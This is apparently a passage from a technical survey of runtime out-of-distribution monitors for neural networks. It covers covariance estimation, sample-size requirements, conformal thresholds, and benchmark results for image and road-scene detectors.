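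The case for separate covariances is stronger in earlier layers. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, used three layers of a DenseNet to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. Separate covariances raised the AUROC from 0.511 to 0.781 in the earliest of the three layers, but lowered it from 0.772 to 0.752 in the one nearest the output.

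Ahuja and colleagues made separate covariances practical by reducing the number of features. They averaged neighbouring values, then applied principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They could sometimes drop 90% of the dimensions and still keep 99.5% of the variance. Going from 512 features to 51 cuts the covariance from 131,328 distinct entries to 1,326.

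The monitor may miss an unusual input that differs from familiar ones only in a direction that the reduction removes. If familiar data lie almost exactly on a line, any departure from the line is a warning sign, but a reduction that keeps only the directions with the most variance would discard it. Researchers disagree about how to treat low-variance directions. *ReMaD* (2026) removes those with the least variance, treating them as noise that may hinder detection, and then inverts the covariance. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) instead looks for relationships that stay constant across familiar images, which are directions with almost no variance.

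Shrinkage keeps every direction but prevents any variance from reaching zero. It replaces the estimated covariance S with

(1 − w) S + w v I,

where v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix and w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w = 0.1 and v = 1, a direction with no observed variation gets a variance of 0.1. A departure of one unit in that direction then adds 10 to the squared distance instead of making it infinite. A formula by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf chooses the weight from the data, so the engineer has nothing to tune.

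Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much detection depends on the covariance estimate. They trained a language model with 768 features to recognise 12 types of chatbot request from five examples each, then tried to detect requests of other types. The AUROC was 0.850 when they estimated the covariance from those 60 examples, and rose to 0.989 when they used 30,000 examples with the same model. Most of the gain came with the first 400 examples, fewer than the number of features, so detection did not require a full-rank covariance estimate.

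Shrinkage recovered much of the loss without extra data, raising the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.944 in another run of the 60-example test. Keeping only the variances did almost as well, at 0.939. Shrinkage made no difference on a different dataset with 1,500 examples, and *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* also found a limited effect. It is mainly useful for small fitting sets, and it takes almost no computing. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) combines shrinkage with a shared covariance in a monitor for object detectors.

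### Kernel estimates, mixtures and flows

Models that assume less about the shape of the density need far more data. For a kernel density estimate, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (2016), give an error that shrinks in proportion to

N^(−4/(4 + d)),

where N is the number of examples and the error is the squared difference from the true density, added up over the whole space. Halving the error takes 2.4 times as much data with one feature, 11 times with ten features and 67 million times with a hundred.

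In his textbook *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986), Bernard Silverman calculated how many examples a kernel estimate needs to give the density at the centre of a standard Gaussian with a relative mean squared error below 0.1.

| Features | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 10 | 842,000 |

The same calculation for 20 features gives about 20 trillion. By this standard, even the 23 or so independent directions that Kim and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 features are far too many for accurate density estimation. A monitor can still work because it has to rank cases, which is easier than estimating their densities accurately. For example, SelfChecker's kernel estimates only have to show which class fits a layer's features best.

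Gaussian mixtures fall between these extremes. Ashtiani, Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2018 that learning a mixture of k Gaussians takes a number of examples proportional to kd²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and ε is the largest error allowed in the probability of any event. For 50 clusters, 512 features and an error of 0.1, this is 1.3 billion. That figure is only a rough guide because the constant is unknown, but a parameter count also suggests a shortage of data. Fifty clusters with full covariances have about 6.6 million parameters, and 50,000 fitting examples provide an average of only 1,000 per cluster, or about two per feature. Designers therefore need to apply the same remedies to each cluster as to a single Gaussian.

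No comparable formula exists for normalizing flows. The kernel estimate's rate is the best that any method can guarantee for all densities of similar smoothness, so a flow can do better only if the real density has a structure that suits it. Engineers have to test whether it does. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) trained flows with 258 million parameters on Cityscapes, a dataset with 2,975 training images of streets. They could do this because they treated every location in an image as a separate example. A full-size image yields 18,432 examples for their three flows, or about 55 million across the dataset. However, neighbouring patches of road look much alike, so the images contain far less independent information than 55 million separate examples would. The usual check, the novelty score on held-out familiar data, is also weak, because detection can fail completely while that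 score barely changes, as the example by Zhang and colleagues showed.

### Setting the threshold

The engineer can set the threshold without knowing whether the density model is accurate. Suppose the monitor scores n calibration examples, and then a new ordinary case arrives. Assume that the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, from lowest to highest. It exceeds the kth lowest calibration score with probability

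(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1),

provided that no scores are tied. To keep the false alarm rate at or below a, the engineer takes (n + 1)(1 − a), rounds it up to a whole number k, and uses the kth lowest score as the threshold. Statisticians call this a conformal threshold. A badly fitted density model also meets the target, but it misses more of the bad cases.

The rule only works if k is no larger than n, which requires

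n ≥ 1/a − 1.

A false alarm rate of 5% needs at least 19 calibration examples, 1% needs 99 and 0.1% needs 999. With 999 examples and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score.

This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 999 examples, the threshold is the single highest score, which varies a lot from set to set, and there is a 5% chance that the monitor's true false alarm rate exceeds 0.3%, three times the target. With 9,999 examples, the threshold for the same target is the tenth-highest score, and there is a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 0.16%. An engineer who needs a dependable rate should collect about ten times the minimum number of examples.

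Monitors with several thresholds need more data. Separate thresholds for ten classes, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, require 999 examples per class, or 9,990 in all. A monitor that flags a case when either of two tests fails, as SRI's does, can allow each test a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. Each threshold then needs 1,999 examples, but both tests can use the same ones. The engineer can also merge the tests into one score before calibration, for instance by rescaling both distances and taking the larger, so that 999 examples are enough.

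Conformal thresholds control false alarms but not missed detections. Dietterich points out that guaranteeing a detection rate would require the distribution of scores for novel cases, which can't come from the good data. Recorded faults are one source. The false-alarm guarantee fails if conditions change, because a new case from a snowy road is not exchangeable with calibration images from dry ones.

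### Showing that false alarms are rare

A safety assessor will want evidence from cases not used for fitting or calibration. If the threshold is the highest calibration score, the monitor cannot raise an alarm on the calibration set, so the absence of alarms there does not show how often it will raise false alarms on new cases.

Suppose a monitor with false alarm rate p runs on n new, independent, ordinary cases. It raises no alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

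p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the monitor raised no alarms, the assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. One alarm during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 and two alarms raise it to about 63,000. The engineer has to fix the length of the test and the permitted number of alarms in advance, since testing until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level.

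A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 20,000, half the maximum the assessor allows, still has only a 22% chance of getting through the 30,000 cases without an alarm. Even the allowed rate of 1 in 10,000 means a false alarm every 17 minutes at ten frames a second. Demonstrating a rate of one false alarm an hour, or 1 in 36,000 frames, takes about 108,000 independent cases.

The same arithmetic applies to missed detections. To show that a monitor catches at least 99% of bad cases, the assessor must test it on about 300 independent bad cases, and it must catch all of them.

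The test cases also have to represent what the system will encounter in use. *Principled Sampling for Anomaly Detection* addresses this problem in computer security. Its tool, Fortuna, draws test inputs from an explicit probability distribution, then estimates the false alarm rate and computes a bound on the estimate's accuracy. It obtained tight bounds for three detectors in less than ten hours each. The bound applies only to the chosen distribution, so a driving system would need a generator whose scenes match real roads. Proving that match may be harder than collecting the data.

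### Why video frames count for so little

A camera at ten frames a second records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but these amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent cases. If the monitor accepts one frame, it will almost certainly accept the next, which shows the same street a tenth of a second later.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate:

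n_eff = n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)).

ρ₁ is the correlation between the monitor's decisions on neighbouring frames, ρ₂ the correlation between frames two apart, and so on. If the correlation decays exponentially with a time constant of five seconds, the denominator is about 100, so an hour of video with 36,000 frames is equivalent to only about 360 independent cases. Reaching 30,000 would then take 83 hours of driving. With a time constant of one minute, it would take 1,000 hours.

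Some correlation lasts for a whole drive because its frames share the same weather, camera and stretch of road. Suppose an engineer records 100 drives of 3,600 frames each, and any two frames from the same drive have a correlation of 0.1. The 360,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,000 independent cases. Longer drives would add almost nothing, since the limit for 100 drives at this correlation is 100/0.1 = 1,000 cases. The engineer needs more drives, preferably on different roads and days.

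Calibration also becomes less reliable, because frames from a new drive are not exchangeable with frames from older drives. One solution is to treat each drive as a single case and record its highest novelty score. With 999 calibration drives, a threshold at the highest of these scores gives a new drive of the same kind at most a 0.1% chance of containing any false alarm. This is much stricter than allowing false alarms on 0.1% of frames, and it takes much more driving to meet.

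### Guarantees for detecting anomalies

Theorists have also studied how much data a monitor needs to detect unusual cases reliably. Siddiqui and colleagues replace the density with the probability of patterns, which are regions such as boxes or ellipsoids in feature space. Counting how often data fall in a region is much easier than estimating a density at a point. For each pattern, the detector divides the observed frequency by the frequency under a uniform background. A case is an outlier if it belongs to any pattern whose ratio is at most a threshold τ.

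The guarantee allows a margin of ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the detector flags every outlier and accepts every case whose patterns all have ratios above τ + ε. Between these limits, it may do either. For a finite list of M patterns, the proof requires

N ≥ (2 / (ε²U²)) · ln(2M/δ)

examples, where U is the smallest background probability of any pattern.

The 40 neurons in the digit classifier of Cheng and colleagues give 80 patterns if each pattern records whether one neuron is on or off, and each pattern has a background probability of 1/2. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula requires about 26,000 examples. Patterns of two neurons raise this to 150,000, and patterns of ten neurons to 26 billion. The requirement rises mainly because U falls from 1/2 for one neuron to 1/1,024 for ten. The number of patterns hardly matters, because it appears inside a logarithm. Siddiqui and colleagues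 describe the data requirement as growing only polynomially, but that treats U as a constant.

For infinite families of patterns, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly the patterns can divide up a set of points. With d features, the VC dimension is 2d for boxes and at most (d² + 3d)/2 for ellipsoids, which gives 1,024 and 131,840 for 512 features. The ellipsoid bound is exactly the number of parameters in a Gaussian, counting its means and distinct covariance entries.

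The proof assumes independent training examples and a perfect search for rare patterns, which may be computationally infeasible. It guarantees only that the detector finds rare patterns, not that those patterns are related to faults. In experiments on three datasets with 9 to 50 features, the detectors came close to their final performance after about 1,024 examples, far fewer than density theory would suggest. On one dataset, however, a version of the detector got steadily worse with more data. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between statistical rarity and the anomalies defined by the dataset's labels. More data improves the estimate of rarity but does not correct such a mismatch.

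Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, offer a guarantee on the detection rate itself. Their "aliens" are cases from classes that the training data lack, such as an unexpected insect species in a survey of streams. The engineer needs a clean set without aliens and an unlabelled mixed set in which a known share s are aliens. Let F₀(x), Fₘ(x) and Fₐ(x) be the shares of clean, mixed and alien cases that score at most x. Since the mixed set contains the other two groups,

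Fₐ(x) = [Fₘ(x) − (1 − s) F₀(x)] / s.

This reveals the distribution of alien scores without any labelled aliens. The engineer then chooses a threshold below which only a small share q of alien scores fall. To detect at least 1 − q − ε of future aliens with probability 1 − δ, each set needs more than

½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] · (1/ε²) · [(2 − s)/s]²

examples. With q, ε and δ all at 0.05, the guarantee is 90% detection. It takes about 315,000 examples per set if 10% of the mixed cases are aliens, and 35 million if 1% are.

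In practice, the method needs less data than the formula specifies. In a simulation with nine features, Liu and colleagues aimed for 98% detection with only 10,000 examples in each set. They detected 97.5% of aliens when the alien share was 10%, and 93.2% when it was 1%. The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score causes more false alarms. On six standard datasets, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

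The assumptions are more restrictive than the sample sizes. Future aliens must come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set, so the guarantee does not cover deliberate attacks or new kinds of fault. The engineer must also know the share of aliens in that set, or an upper limit on it. Overestimating the share by up to one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points. In a longer version of the work, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues test nine ways of estimating the share. But Dietterich notes that the data do not determine it in general. Reasonable assumptions can give a lower limit, Dietterich adds, but the guarantee requires an upper one.

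Detecting whether a dataset contains any anomalies at all takes a lot of data when they are rare. In *Rare anomalies require large datasets*, Klüttermann and Müller (2025) ran more than three million statistical tests on artificial data with ten features, comparing clean sets with contaminated ones. A 50% chance of noticing the contamination required about c/s² cases, where s is the share of anomalies and c ranged from 2 to 30 depending on the detector. The share is squared because N cases contain sN anomalies, while chance fluctuations in a count are of the order of √N, so the anomalies stand out only when N exceeds roughly 1/s². An operator would therefore need at least two million recent inputs for a 50% chance of noticing that 1 in 1,000 was unfamiliar.

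### Memory and time for each input

Computing is a smaller problem than data for most of these models. The table assumes 512 features, ten classes, 50,000 fitting examples and four bytes per number, except in the last row, which uses the size of the flows in SAFe. The last column gives the time a processor needs to read the model once from memory at 20 gigabytes a second. This is a rough estimate of the time per input when the monitor handles one input at a time.

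| Model | Numbers stored | Memory | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class, shared covariance | 136,000 | 0.5 MB | 0.03 ms |
| One Gaussian per class, separate covariances | 1.3 million | 5.3 MB | 0.3 ms |
| Mixture of 50 clusters | 6.6 million | 26 MB | 1.3 ms |
| Kernel estimate or nearest neighbours | 25.6 million | 102 MB | 5 ms |
| Three normalizing flows | 258 million | 1 GB | 52 ms |

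A nearest-neighbour monitor scores a case by its distance to the closest stored examples, so it needs as much memory as a kernel estimate unless the designer discards some examples. The extra memory may be worthwhile, since Dietterich reports that nearest neighbours and isolation forests, which use random decision trees, did best of eight detectors on nearly 12,000 benchmark datasets made from tabular data.

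Gaussians are also quick to fit. Computing a shared covariance takes one pass through the fitting set, and Linderman and colleagues fit their more elaborate models in minutes, even on large datasets. Training the flows in SAFe used up to 4.8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

In recent systems, most of the running time goes to steps other than the density model. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process one street image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels on a workstation graphics card. Delić and colleagues report that 75% of this time goes to refining the result with a separate network that outlines objects. The remaining 1.9 seconds cover two feature networks and the flows, which score every location under each of 19 classes, about 350,000 evaluations per image. Even this part would be about 19 times too slow for ten frames a second.

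Attributions can also take far more computing than the density model that uses them. If integrated gradients starts its path from a blank image, the monitored network has to run once for each point on the path. A monitor like SRI's could therefore multiply the computing per image by 20 or more, while its Gaussians add almost nothing. Starting the path from a baseline in the last hidden layer would avoid this, because only the output layer would have to run again.

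## Image benchmarks: telling familiar inputs from strange ones

A density model that is practical to fit and run may still fail to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Researchers usually test this with two image collections. They train a network on one collection, such as CIFAR-10, and fit the density model to the same training images. They then score new images from that collection and images from another, such as photographs of house numbers, and measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

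This design makes monitors easy to compare. They all read the same network and score the same images, and an image's source determines whether it counts as unfamiliar. The AUROC also doesn't depend on the proportion of unfamiliar images. In service, however, that proportion strongly affects what fraction of a monitor's flags are correct. If a monitor accepts 95% of familiar images and rejects 90% of unfamiliar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

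The two collections differ in camera, resolution and compression as well as content, and any of these can change the features, so the experiment does not show which difference the monitor responds to. The experiment also counts every unfamiliar image as bad, even if the network handles it correctly. That is reasonable when the network has no label for what the image shows, because its prediction must then be wrong. Li and colleagues call this a semantic shift and distinguish it from a covariate shift, such as added noise or a change from photographs to cartoons. Under a covariate shift, the right label is still available, so the network may still be right.

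A variant of the experiment trains the network on some classes from a single image collection and uses the rest as unfamiliar images. This removes most differences in camera and format between the familiar and unfamiliar images. The network is also certain to misclassify every unfamiliar image, because it never learned that image's class.

### Patterns, ranges and clusters

The first tests of activation patterns used only new images of the familiar kind. Cheng and colleagues counted how many of the images their monitor flagged were misclassified. Their percentages correspond to 119 errors among 10,000 handwritten digits. When the monitor required an exact match with a stored pattern, it flagged 766 digits, including 82 of the errors. When it allowed differences of up to two bits, it flagged 60 digits, including 19 of the errors. This tolerance removed 94% of the false alarms but also 77%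 of the detections.

On German traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop-sign class and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. With a tolerance of three bits, 54.54% of the images it flagged were misclassified. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 240 images, so 54.54% probably means 6 errors among 11 flagged images.

Hashemi and colleagues used the split-collection experiment to compare one Gaussian per neuron with the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues on digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They adjusted the Gaussian monitor's threshold until its false alarms roughly matched those of the boxes. The Gaussians mostly detected at least as many unfamiliar images as the boxes, and clearly more on CIFAR-10. This is surprising because the Gaussians treat each neuron separately, while several boxes per class capture some of the dependence between neurons. But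 the boxes cover even the most extreme training examples, which a range based on a Gaussian leaves out.

On the digits, the Gaussians detected 73.5% of unfamiliar images when they monitored only the eighth layer and 44.6% when they monitored only the fifth. Monitoring layers five to eight raised detection to 80.0%, but the share of flags that fell on familiar images also rose, from 6.4% with the eighth layer alone to 9.8%. Hashemi and colleagues call this share the false alarm rate, but unlike the usual rate, it depends on the proportion of test images that are familiar.

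Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) later combined the two ideas in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*. They divided each class into clusters and fitted a Gaussian range to every neuron within each cluster. They tested only inputs the network got wrong, with thresholds set to accept 90% of correctly classified familiar images. The table gives the percentage of errors detected for a CIFAR-10 network with 64 neurons in the monitored layer. The last column is for a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix.

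| Misclassified inputs | Ranges, no clusters | Ranges, three clusters | Full Gaussian, no clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 5.2 | 21.7 | 24.2 |
| Traffic signs | 19.0 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Textures | 4.0 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Altered contrast | 12.0 | 32.4 | 42.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 1.6 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

Flagging 10% of inputs at random would detect about 10% of each kind. The ranges without clusters did worse than that on nine of the eleven kinds in the full results. Clustering improved the ranges on every kind, but the full Gaussian still beat them on six. Clustering made the full Gaussian worse on every kind, and with three clusters its detection of misclassified familiar images fell to 16.2%. Clusters probably help the ranges by capturing some of the correlations between neurons, which a full covariance matrix already includes.

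Detection was easier with traffic signs. With three clusters, the monitor for a traffic-sign network detected 50% of misclassified familiar signs, 63% of misclassified Chinese signs and 75% of CIFAR-10 images, while rejecting 10% of correct predictions.

### From classifiers to object detectors

An object detector may find dozens of objects in one image, so no single predicted class applies to a whole hidden layer. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022), Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues therefore stored one range per neuron, regardless of class. They computed the ranges from 500 Cityscapes images and used another 100 to set a conformal threshold with a target false alarm rate of 5%. The monitor counts the neurons whose values fall outside their ranges. The table shows how many of 100 test images it flagged when applied to the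 last hidden layer.

| Test images | Flagged out of 100 |
|---|---|
| New Cityscapes images | 3 |
| Cityscapes with Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7 |
| Cityscapes with Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91 |
| Cityscapes with Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 100 |
| Cityscapes with a weak deliberate attack | 65 |
| Cityscapes with a strong deliberate attack | 100 |
| KITTI, another driving dataset | 100 |
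| A2D2, another driving dataset | 100 |

The monitor's perfect scores on KITTI and A2D2 may be a weakness. KITTI, like Cityscapes, shows German streets from a moving car, and a useful object detector should cope with a change of camera. Hashemi and colleagues do not report how well the detector performed on these images, so many of the flags could be false alarms. Even the mildest noise made the detector miss many objects, though it still found large ones, and the monitor accepted 93 of the 100 images with this noise. Its flags depended more on how much the images differed from Cityscapes than on how much the detector's performance suffered.

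### Linking the layers

The Latent Sequential Gaussian Mixture, which links clusters in successive layers, has the best record of the older designs. Xu and colleagues tested it on five combinations of network and training dataset, each against seven unfamiliar sources, and tuned none of the monitors on unfamiliar examples. By their count, it had the highest AUROC in 33 of 35 comparisons, excluding Generalized ODIN, a method that retrains the network and lowered its accuracy by up to 3.74 percentage points. Including that method reduces the count to 30.

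Winning 33 of 35 comparisons makes the linked mixture's lead look larger than it was. Fifteen of the comparisons used artificial noise, which is easy to detect, and six of the wins were ties at a rounded AUROC of 1.00. On real photographs, the margin over the best rival depended on the network. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it was never more than 0.003. The linked mixture gained most on TinyImageNet, a harder collection with more classes. There it separated photographs of scenes from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.942, against 0.876 for the best rival.

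The main comparison also omits house numbers, the source that had caused the most trouble for density models of pixels. Xu and colleagues did include them when they varied the number of clusters, and 300 clusters per layer gave the best results on most sources but the worst on house numbers. An engineer without examples of the unfamiliar source could not have known which setting to choose, although the automatic method that Xu and colleagues recommend did well in all their tests.

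### What the features contain

All these monitors use the same features, so Li and colleagues asked how much of the remaining error comes from the features themselves. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet: two ResNets and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The unfamiliar images were plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection, objects from ImageNet-OOD that fall outside the 1,000 training classes, and textures.

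For each pairing, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features. No real monitor has such labels, but even with them the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups on the difficult sources. They treat 1 minus the oracle's AUROC as an error that no feature-based method can remove.

That conclusion is too strong mathematically, because a linear classifier is not the best possible detector. If unfamiliar features formed a small cloud in the middle of a larger familiar one, no flat boundary would separate them, but distance from the centre would. The oracle is better understood as a good estimate of how well the features can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The network that gave dogs much the same features as cats is an extreme example of poor separation, even though it was 95% accurate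 on the classes it had learned.

A second error occurs when the features do contain the difference but the distance barely reflects it. Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, so chance variation in the irrelevant directions can obscure a difference in the useful ones. Suppose the features are Gaussian and unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations in a single direction. The distance computed in that direction alone has an AUROC of 0.97. Adding 511 directions in which the two groups do not differ reduces the AUROC to about 0.58.

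To measure this effect, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

An engineer cannot reproduce this gain in practice, because choosing the directions requires examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for one source do not work for others. For the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that source but made detection of textures and iNaturalist images much worse. Training a network with an extra class for unfamiliar objects has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained such a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines,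 using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in that class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Two improved scores are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, and ViM combines features with class scores. Against ImageNet-OOD, both improved detection with the ResNets, but made little difference or reduced it with the vision transformers. On the transformers, neither performed nearly as well as the distance using directions chosen by the oracle.

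In the test with two Glow models, the better density model was worse at detection. The same can happen with density models of features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian per class, with shared covariance, to the features of a ResNet-50. They then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The model fitted new familiar images less and less well, but its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. Shrinking a covariance also helped in the chatbot test by Talur and colleagues, which had only 60 examples for fitting. A shortage of data cannot explain Li and colleagues' result, because ImageNet has more than a million examples. A more likely reason is that the identity matrix gives less weight to directions with little variance, which were mostly irrelevant in the ImageNet test.

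A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen even with an exact density. If familiar values follow N(0,1) and unfamiliar ones follow N(2,1), the true familiar density separates them with an AUROC of 0.86. A wrong model centred far to the left achieves 0.92 because it flags only high values, and the unfamiliar values are high. It would fail if the unfamiliar values were low instead.

### Large pretrained networks and road scenes

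Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more features, but Li and colleagues found that this reduces the first kind of error only slowly. The largest of the 12 networks in their main comparison was DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data. Even with this network, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six monitoring scores performed worse than the oracle on every network, and choosing the right directions again made up much of the difference.

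SAFe, a 2026 road-scene system by Delić and colleagues, uses DINOv3, the successor to this network. It fits three normalizing flows to features from two frozen DINOv3 networks, a transformer and a convolutional network. Each flow learns the density of the features at an image location given the class of object there, and Cityscapes labels provide the classes. At runtime, SAFe adds up each flow's densities for all 19 classes, weighted by how common each class is, then combines the results from the three flows.

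Road-scene studies usually report average precision, which summarises the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous as the threshold varies. They also report the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalous ones. Delić and colleagues changed parts of the system one at a time and averaged these figures, in per cent, over three validation datasets.

| Density model | Average precision | Normal pixels flagged |
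|---|---|---|
| One flow, convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels | 51.9 | 17.7 |
| One flow, DINOv3 convolutional network, no class information | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| The same flow with class information | 68.7 | 7.8 |
| One flow with class information, DINOv3 transformer | 77.5 | 3.4 |
| Three flows with class information, both DINOv3 networks | 82.5 | 3.4 |

The choice of features mattered most. Replacing a transformer trained on ImageNet labels with the DINOv3 transformer raised average precision from 27.6% to 77.5%, a far larger gain than any change to the flow. Class information added 10.7 percentage points.

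The full system then uses a separate network to outline objects, spreads the scores over each whole object, and suppresses regions that this network recognises as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. These steps raised the average precision from 82.5% to 91.5%, but on a dataset of small objects on the road they also raised the share of normal pixels flagged from 2.5% to 11.0%. They improved other detectors too, so part of SAFe's performance comes from these steps rather than from its density model.

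On SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark for unexpected objects in road scenes, SAFe reached an average precision of 95.5% for small obstacles and 95.9% for larger anomalies. It beat all six other methods that use large pretrained networks, including three that are also density-based. Those three train on stand-ins for unfamiliar objects, while SAFe's flows learn only from familiar scenes. SAFe's lead over the best of them was 1.1 points for obstacles and 0.3 for larger anomalies. A detector without a large pretrained network scored slightly higher than SAFe on larger anomalies, at 96.3%.

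Results were less even on ISSU, a larger road-scene benchmark, when the flows were trained only on Cityscapes. In the still images, average precision was 93.8% for obstacles on the road but only 32.1% for anomalies anywhere in the scene, where the best other method reached 56.4%. Cityscapes covers only some of the objects that appear beside roads, so flows trained on it may flag many harmless objects as anomalies.

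### The gain from joint modelling

An experiment to isolate the gain from a joint density would keep the network, the features and the fitting set fixed and change only the score. It would compare four scores: a density over the features alone, a density over the features given the predicted class, the sum of separate scores for input, features and output, and a single density over all three. None of these studies made that comparison, and neither did the SRI team.

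Xu and colleagues came closest to measuring the benefit of linking hidden layers. They compared their linked mixtures with a mixture on each layer alone. The best single layer depended on the source of the unfamiliar inputs, while the linked model did well on all sources. But a monitor that added the scores of the separate mixtures might have been just as consistent. Without that comparison, we don't know whether the links themselves help.

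The class information in SAFe improves the density of the features, but the score sums over classes and ignores the deployed network's prediction, so it misses mismatched labels. A distance to the nearest class misses them too. *Hierarchical Visual Categories Modeling* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses "joint" differently, to mean learning the features and their Gaussian mixtures at the same time, which requires retraining the network.

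The most direct evidence on combining features with outputs is discouraging. Li and colleagues put Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence on the same scale and added them. The sum beat both individual scores on textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. But adding the scores cannot detect an unusual pairing of ordinary features with an ordinary output, so modelling features and outputs jointly could still help.

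## Experiments on which examples the monitor is fitted to

The image benchmarks compared scores without varying the fitting set, which was usually all of the network's training images. Other experiments keep the monitor fixed and vary the examples it is fitted to. The right examples depend on what the monitor is supposed to detect.

### Errors or foreign inputs

Guérin and colleagues want monitors judged by whether they catch the network's errors, and treat detecting foreign inputs as only a proxy for that. To test this proxy, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which accepts every familiar image and rejects every foreign one. They ran two networks on three familiar datasets and paired each dataset with nine foreign ones. Three contained new classes, three contained familiar images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial examples. In at least half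 of the tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse on the altered images and the attacks. All the errors it missed were on familiar images. It also rejected many altered and attacked images that the network had classified correctly.

The result depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a network correctly classifies 95% of 10,000 familiar images, and a test adds 10,000 images of new classes. A perfect detector of new classes then catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. If the test adds only 100 images of new classes, which is closer to ordinary use, the detector catches 100 of the 600 errors, or 17%.

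Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors under both standards, and the ranking changed with the standard. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching foreign images. Thresholds may partly explain this. The box monitor has none, while the other five used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, and finding that threshold requires labelled bad cases.

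The older standard has some merit. A network can be right about a strange input by luck, and the error standard then counts flagging that input as a false alarm. Measuring errors also requires labelled data from the conditions of use. But wrong answers are what cause harm, and later work has moved towards the error standard, including the tests in which Hashemi and colleagues combined boxes with Gaussians.

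### Leaving out what the network gets wrong

A monitor meant to catch errors should not be fitted to examples that the network gets wrong. There are few such examples; one network in the Guérin study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images (about 0.25%). In a two-dimensional map of the features, these images lay far from the compact clusters of their classes, and a box that had to include them became much larger.

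The researchers fitted one simple box per class, both with and without the misclassified images, and averaged the results over all 54 combinations of network and foreign dataset.

| Fitting set | Share of errors caught | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| All training images | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Correctly classified images only | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Guérin and colleagues conclude that the smaller set gives a better monitor, which catches more errors. It also discards slightly more valid predictions, although they conclude that it does not. Even if precision stayed at 0.68, catching two more errors in every hundred would add about one false alarm, and their statistical test found a small but significant loss of precision.

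The refitted monitor also could not have caught fewer errors than the original. A box around fewer points always lies inside the box around all of them, so the refitted monitor flags everything the original flagged. Shrinking the original boxes by a few per cent would have raised the detection rate too. A stricter test would shrink them until both monitors raised the same number of false alarms, then compare how many errors each caught.

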